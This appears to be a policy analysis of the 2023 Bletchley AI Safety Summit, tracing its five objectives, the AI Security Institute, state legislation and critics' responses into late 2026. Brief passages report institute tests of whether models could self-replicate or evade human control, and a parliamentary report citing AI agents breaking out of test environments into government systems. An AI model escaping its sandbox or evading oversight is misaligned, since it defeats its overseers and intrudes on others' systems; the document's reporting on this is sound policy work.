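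Legislators have gone furthest. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, but with a 72-hour reporting deadline. Both states have in effect turned the voluntary policies of 2023 into legal duties. Several participants at Bletchley had said that voluntary commitments would need "a legal or regulatory footing in due course". The Bletchley and Seoul summits helped to make it normal for companies to publish a framework, and it is easier to legislate for a document that most of the big companies already produce. But the states passed these laws after long arguments of their own, and it would be a stretch to credit DSIT with them.

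In Britain, the government was still asking companies to cooperate voluntarily. In 2026 a parliamentary committee wrote to ministers about a safety incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and asked whether voluntary commitments "remain sufficient" (UK Parliament). When Burnham set out his four guardrails that November, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

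### Research, testing and standards

The fourth objective had the most lasting result. DSIT wanted to identify areas where countries might collaborate on safety research, including developing new standards and testing what models can do. Sunak went further and launched a permanent state body, the AI Safety Institute, to do the testing.

Much of the institute already existed as the Frontier AI Taskforce. When the taskforce issued its second progress report just before the summit, it was 18 weeks old and had eleven partner organisations and a research programme ready to show on the summit's first day. The £100 million was also the taskforce's money. The summit added a permanent home for the work, international attention and a promise of access to unreleased models.

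In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government gave two main reasons for doing this itself. Developers' own safety research followed no common standard of quality, and a proper test of whether a model could help with a weapon requires very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold.

The agreement on access to models was weaker than it sounded in the UK government's Chair's Summary, which reported that states would test the next generation of models before companies released them. The agreement is set out in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement from a session on 2 November with ten countries, the EU and nine companies (counting Google and Google DeepMind as one). China did not take part. No company undertakes in the statement to hand over a model. Participants "acknowledged" that someone should rigorously assess new models before and after deployment,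 and governments "plan" to invest in testing, "depending on their circumstances". The statement also makes each government responsible for ensuring that outsiders evaluate the models developed in its own country. Since most of the companies were American, this gave the US government the leading role and left the UK dependent on goodwill.

In May 2024, after reports that some companies had not let the institute test their models before release, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called on the next government to name any developer that had refused access and publish the developer's reasons. Because the arrangement was voluntary, the government could do little about a refusal except publicise it.

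In February 2025 DSIT renamed the body the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. At Bletchley the government had promised that the institute would explore all the risks, "from social harms including bias and misinformation" to loss of control. The change narrowed that remit and brought it closer to the scope DSIT had set in September 2023. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* criticised a turn towards defence, pointing to a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and to the security weaknesses of frontier models. But loss of control stayed on the agenda. Kyle, then Secretary of State, wrote to Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users.

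The UK AI Security Institute has since produced evidence that did not exist in 2023. According to its trends report, its staff compare models with PhD-level experts on planning laboratory work in chemistry and biology, and use simplified tasks to test whether a model could speed up AI research or copy itself onto other computers. At the end of 2025, the institute found that some of the abilities a model would need to evade human control were improving, but it could not establish whether models would use them.

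In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK AI Security Institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). Two weeks later it emerged that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the British testers until American officials had examined them. One official said this was "because they're American companies", according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, who had led Downing Street's preparations for Bletchley, acknowledged that the institute had no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

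None of this breached the 2023 statement, which had left the main responsibility with the developer's home country. The Trump administration reversed its position in October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Stan reported that Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models, but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

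Money has been less of a problem. The institute is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. The 2026 Budget added £500 million to a group of programmes that includes such testing, cyber defence, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. Burnham, a Labour Prime Minister, credited his Conservative predecessor Sunak with founding what he called "a global asset".

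The objective has made the least progress on standards. Participants at Bletchley agreed that the world needed common safety standards that scientists could measure. Three years later, the institute was preparing to publish details of new international standards for the G20 to discuss.

### Showing AI used for good

The last objective was to "showcase" how safe development would let people use AI for good. It required no agreement, and none of the eight round tables on the first day was devoted to it. The UK government gave it two paragraphs in the Chair's Summary. They mostly report that participants discussed health, education and climate change, and "welcomed the exchange of ideas".

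The one concrete item was AI for Development, an £80 million programme that Britain announced with Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others to support responsible AI in Africa. Its purpose was worthwhile, and it answered a complaint from several participants that poorer countries would feel the effects of AI without the means to build it. But it did not show, as DSIT had intended, that making AI safe is what allows people to benefit from it. A fund for African researchers and institutions is evidence about access to AI and has little bearing on that causal claim.

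The objective probably had a diplomatic use, because it offered something to governments that cared more about growth than about catastrophe. The Declaration accordingly opens with the benefits of AI. Burnham's fourth guardrail serves the same purpose in 2026. He told MPs that AI should be "a force for good" and gave health research as his example.

| Objective | Result in 2023 | Position in 2026 |
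|---|---|---|
| Shared understanding of the risks | Bletchley Declaration; "State of the Science" report commissioned | Second full edition of the report published; British institute warns that capabilities may outrun control |
| Process for collaboration | Further summits agreed for Korea and France | Three more summits held; institutes' network renamed; Britain taking AI safety to the G20 |
| Measures for companies | Seven companies' voluntary policies | Twelve published policies by December 2025; legal duties in California, and in New York from January 2027 |
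| Research, testing and standards | AI Safety Institute launched; non-binding testing statement | Institute renamed and well funded; access still voluntary; international standards in preparation |
| AI used for good | £80 million AI for Development programme | One of the four guardrails Britain is proposing to the G20 |

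## How civil society, Parliament and other governments responded

### The consultation

DSIT did most of its consulting after it had set the five objectives. Places at Bletchley were limited, so most people with a view on AI had to give it elsewhere. DSIT had announced four October events, but the number grew to 24. The UK government ran some of them with partners including the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade body techUK. It also held separate round tables for chief executives, venture capital firms and think tanks. Ministers attended most of the events.

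In a summary of what they had heard, officials wrote that participants "broadly agreed with the risks of frontier AI" on the summit's agenda. This is weak evidence of support for DSIT's scope, because officials did not ask for evidence or check whether people shared a position, and they warned that a statement in the summary might be one person's view. Participants could also agree that these risks mattered without agreeing that the summit should leave out other risks.

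Participants also raised concerns about deepfakes, disinformation, phishing, biased decisions, job losses and autonomous weapons, most of which do not depend on the most advanced models. Some worried that complicated rules would favour large foreign companies over British start-ups. Participants also supported the white paper's approach of regulating outcomes, from which the summit had departed.

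Of the summit's results, the "State of the Science" report most closely matches the consultation. Participants had wanted a clearer, evidence-based picture of the risks, and officials concluded that the UK could lead an assessment of the research worldwide. But others were asking for the same thing. According to Clifford, Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, had called for a body like the UN's panel of climate scientists. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, had also argued for an expert panel, as its president at the time recalled (Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*).

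### What civil society objected to

On 30 October, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter calling the summit "a missed opportunity". The Trades Union Congress, which represents 48 British unions, coordinated the letter with the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data, a campaign for public control over data and AI. Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* lists Amnesty International, Liberty, Mozilla and the main American and European union confederations among the signatories. Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* also lists members of the House of Lords.

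The signatories objected that the summit focused on "remote" existential risks while people were already losing jobs because of algorithmic decisions, or being refused fair loan terms because of their postcode. They also raised predictive policing and the pressure on artists and small firms from large technology companies. They argued that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations" for managing future risks, which they did not dismiss altogether. That is plausible for rules on liability or independent audits, which would apply to any system, but less convincing for biological weapons, where testers need secret knowledge that a regulator of lenders or employers would never acquire.

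Amnesty International made the same objection, citing governments' own use of the technology. Damini Satija, who led its Algorithmic Accountability Lab, pointed out that Sunak had praised AI a week earlier as a way to catch benefit fraud. She said that an earlier trial of such technology by Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had unfairly singled out disabled people for fraud investigations, and that the Dutch tax authorities had used a discriminatory system to look for fraud in child benefit claims. Amnesty had exposed the Dutch system in 2021, and the victims were still waiting for redress. These cases are relevant to DSIT's plan to leave bias to domestic policy, because a government that wants to use such systems has less reason to restrict them.

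The signatories also objected to who was invited. They called the involvement of civil society "selective and limited" and wanted the communities most exposed to AI to have an equal say. Kate Bell of the TUC said that working people had "yet to be given a seat at the table". This complaint was separate from the one about subject matter, since DSIT could have invited more unions and still discussed only frontier AI. DSIT's argument that other forums were handling bias and job losses addresses the complaint about subject matter, but it does not explain why people whose work frontier AI might change should have so little part in discussing it.

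Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, put the complaint about exclusion to Mian a week after the summit. Mian told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the split reported in the press, between civil society groups worried about present harms and companies and technical organisations worried about existential ones, was "massively oversold". He said the civil society groups at Bletchley did not all belong to one camp, and the companies did a lot of work on bias. He added that some "long-term" risks might not be long-term, given how fast the models were developing.

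Mian was right that people can be concerned about both kinds of risk. But the government chose which groups attended Bletchley, so the variety of guests is weak evidence of what the excluded groups thought. He also did not mention trade unions, whose absence was one of the main complaints in the letter.

### Support for a narrow summit, and for a stronger one

The summit also had supporters outside the industry. Caetano and Simpson-Young (2023), in *Gradient Institute policy recommendations for the AI Safety Summit (1-2 Nov 2023)*, denied that misuse and loss of control were speculative. They mainly argued that the gap between AI's capability and its safety was growing, because demand for capable models is high and a company can make a model more capable by buying more chips, while making it safe takes research and skilled people. They also thought a catastrophe would deprive the public of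 AI's benefits, much as the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima had set back nuclear power.

They overstated the evidence when they wrote that existing frontier models were "proven" to be able to help a non-expert cause a pandemic, because nobody had yet studied this properly. They also warned that developers might steer the summit to protect their market position and escape responsibility for harm, and they wanted legal liability to feature prominently in the discussions. They proposed an international body to set minimum standards and certify that each country's rules met them.

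Andrea Miotti, of the campaign group Control AI, went much further. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a paper written for the summit, called the summit's focus on frontier systems and extinction "crucial" but argued that voluntary measures would not work. Under the companies' policies, a developer may carry on until tests show that a model is dangerous. Miotti wanted the developer to prove safety first, as in other high-risk industries, and noted that nobody had a complete list of dangerous abilities to test for. The paper proposed a worldwide ban on training any model with more than 10²⁴ operations, except in a single international laboratory. The EU later set a threshold ten times higher, above which it applies extra rules rather than a ban.

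Before the summit, Miotti had said it would be "insufficient" if it endorsed voluntary measures and let companies keep building larger models without limit. Bletchley fits that description, although participants in the round table for scientists came closer to Miotti's view. According to the UK government, they said the burden of proof on safety should stay with the companies selling AI.

Miotti and the signatories of the open letter disagreed about which dangers were urgent, but they and the Gradient Institute all distrusted the companies. *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, was more favourable, concluding that the summit had moved the world forward on AI safety, "for all the carping".

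### Parliament

The Commons committee that questioned Mian had published an interim report on AI in August 2023, which set out twelve challenges for governments. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Bletchley Park AI summit SITC Chair comment* (2023), issued as the summit closed, its chair, Greg Clark, called the summit successful and agreed with the Declaration about the risks, but said that existential risk was "just one of the 12". He said others needed an urgent response, including bias, faked speech, the use of AI to identify people from their data, and whether developers should have to publish their models. He also pointed out that the government had not yet answered the interim report or the white paper consultation that had closed in June.

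Clark wanted the government to give the other eleven challenges the same urgency, but did not object to holding a summit on frontier AI. The committee had recommended a narrowly focused AI bill, but that November's King's Speech, which lists the government's planned legislation, did not include one. When Tracey Crouch, a Conservative member, asked why, Mian said the department had seen no evidence that regulators lacked the powers they needed, though his uncertainty about the Electoral Commission showed that the department had not finished checking.

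### The United States

US Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech at the US embassy in London on the summit's first day and joined the meeting at Bletchley the next day. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), she accepted that AI-assisted cyber attacks and biological weapons demanded global action. But she suggested it was also "existential" for a pensioner to lose his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, or for a father to go to prison because of biased facial recognition. She said AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk".

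Harris's speech challenged the summit's agenda, but DSIT's definition of AI safety was as broad as hers. DSIT used its definition as background to a narrow meeting, while the White House had issued an executive order that week covering both ends of the range of risks. The order required developers to give the government the results of their safety tests and set up a programme to collect reports of unsafe AI in hospitals. Harris also announced an American AI Safety Institute and draft rules for the government's own use of AI. She called the companies' voluntary commitments an initial step and wanted legislation to follow.

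Clark cited these measures a week later to criticise the British government. He told Mian that the draft rules would require every federal agency to appoint a chief AI officer within 60 days, and that they covered uses such as predicting reoffending, deciding immigration status and screening tenants. He thought Britain was "very much behind". Mian replied that it was moving very quickly on safety. Clark asked whether bias in tenant screening was not a safety matter. Mian agreed that safety included present problems, and by that definition Britain was moving quickly on only part of it.

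### The EU, China and India

The EU's public remarks fitted DSIT's scope fairly well. In a session on priorities for 2024, von der Leyen said that machines could now "act intelligently" and that their complexity made safety more complex (*Remarks of President von der Leyen*, 2023). Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Ursula von der Leyen highlights issue of responsibility* reports that she also called for safety standards "accepted worldwide". The EU probably found a narrow summit easy to accept because it was already negotiating its own AI Act, which would cover many of the harms DSIT had left out.

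China was more concerned about who would develop and govern AI. Wu Zhaohui, its vice minister of science and technology, said that countries of any size had "equal rights to develop and use AI", according to Reuters. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* reports that the Chinese delegation wanted developing countries to have more say in governing AI, and asked governments to give development and security equal importance. The delegation also promoted a rival framework, the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China had launched two weeks earlier. China supported stronger control of AI's risks, so its position was compatible with DSIT's focus on two risks, but it would have given much more weight to the fifth objective, on using AI for good.

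India based its argument on the experience of social media. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, its minister for electronics and IT, said that governments had let innovation get ahead of regulation and ended up with "toxicity, misinformation and the weaponisation" of the internet, according to ANI's *India looks at AI with prism of openness, safety, trust and accountability* (2023). The government portal IndiaAI (2023) reported that India wanted safety and trust for users and accountability for platforms. These aims concern products that people already use. They overlap with DSIT's agenda but suggest a broader idea of safety than preventing catastrophe.

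### What the closed negotiations hide

Public speeches are a poor guide to what governments asked for in private. The government published summaries of the round tables without saying who held which view, and Clifford would not discuss the negotiations over the Declaration. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which country asked for a particular phrase, what the drafters removed, or whether anyone made signing conditional on a change of scope. Clifford did say that the definition of frontier AI had been contentious beforehand and that the text had to stay "relatively high-level".

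When Clark asked where agreement had been hardest, Clifford named three unresolved questions:

- Should developers release powerful models openly? Supporters value transparency and do not want a few American companies to control the technology. Opponents point out that nobody can recall a dangerous model after its release.
- How broad is AI safety, and does it include bias and unequal economic effects?
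- What should happen to the countries that use AI but cannot afford to build it, if a handful of companies in the United States, Britain and China make all the leading models?

Cuéllar, who chaired a round table, describes the argument over scope similarly. Some delegates urged the others not to forget bias, disinformation and disruption to jobs, while others wanted poorer countries to share in the technology. Few people denied that these things mattered, and the argument was mostly about how to deal with them. His account is useful, but Carnegie had advised the British government on the summit, and he made at least one mistake. He wrote that China, Brazil, India and Indonesia had signed the commitment on testing models before release. Only a smaller group of allied countries had agreed to it, and Clifford told MPs that Britain had never intended to include China in that session.

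### Whether the scope moved

The agenda was already widening at Bletchley, in the round table on integrating frontier AI into society. Marietje Schaake of Stanford University chaired the discussion, which covered crime, election disruption and global inequality. Participants used language close to Harris's, describing the societal risks of known frontier systems as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". They wanted governments to apply existing rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property. They also wanted testers to measure a model's effects on society in the setting where people use it, much as the Ada Lovelace Institute had argued.

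This brought election disinformation clearly within the summit's scope, at least when someone makes it with a leading model. The simple hiring tool and the benefit fraud system remained outside it because the round table was still about frontier AI. The open letter came too late to have put the subject on the agenda, but earlier criticism may have helped, as Birtwistle believed.

The Declaration moved in the same direction. In its opening paragraph, the UK and the other signatories call for AI that is "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" and welcome work to protect human rights. Clifford told MPs that the text also covered how AI might worsen existing social harms. Governments can easily agree to such wording, and the negotiators may have added it to satisfy critics, to win over particular countries or because similar phrases appear in most international statements on AI.

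Later summits widened the agenda beyond Bletchley's focus on the safety of advanced AI. According to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), Seoul added the opportunities of advanced AI, and Paris added topics with no special link to advanced systems, such as the future of work, innovation and culture. India called its February 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit.

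The hosts' own priorities are the simplest explanation. Clifford said in 2023 that South Korea and France had agreed to host AI safety summits but could decide the scope themselves. Bletchley's critics did not clearly get what they wanted either. A session on the future of work covers a subject the TUC cared about, but Amnesty had asked for regulation, and a summit that celebrates innovation may produce less of it. *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* said that earlier meetings had laid the groundwork for safety and that the Paris summit was "focused on action".

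Velasco and colleagues saw drawbacks in the wider agenda, because no other forum dealt specifically with the most capable systems and a summit on everything could get caught up in older disputes, such as how to govern social media. They proposed two tracks, one on advanced AI for the countries and companies that build it, and another on AI in the public interest for a larger group. Henry de Zoete and Yoshua Bengio, two of the co-authors, had both worked on Bletchley or its results, so the paper's preference for the summit's original focus is not surprising. The plan would keep that focus but leave many poorer countries out of the discussions on risk, which is close to what China had complained about.

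By late 2026 British politicians had returned to the risk of losing control of AI. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warned that frontier models were advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks. The MPs cited incidents in which AI agents had broken out of test environments and got into government systems. They identified the lack of any statutory power to obtain access to models and the need for a power to stop dangerous development, among other gaps in British law. Three years earlier, Clark's committee had asked ministers to look beyond frontier AI, and the new report keeps some of that wider focus in a chapter on digital rights.

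Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told the Prime Minister on 30 November that the urgent debate was about companies using AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop". By Byrne's account, Burnham replied by reading out a letter from the AI Security Institute, which said it was uncertain whether AI could ever build more capable AI with no human involvement. Burnham also told MPs of evidence that AI had assisted a cyber attack on the work and pensions ministry the week before, according to The Straits Times. New capabilities and incidents like these explain the renewed interest better than campaigners' writing from 2023 does.

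The suspicion of industry has also lasted. When Anthropic issued a warning about AI in September 2026, Krasodomski (2026) argued in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, a commentary for the London think tank Chatham House, that governments should take it seriously but not let it be used to justify entrenching American companies or escalating the rivalry with China. In December, Krasodomski (2026) urged Britain in *How the UK should push for safer AI* to use its G20 presidency to secure global guardrails against loss of control, adding that it would need the support of the United States and China.
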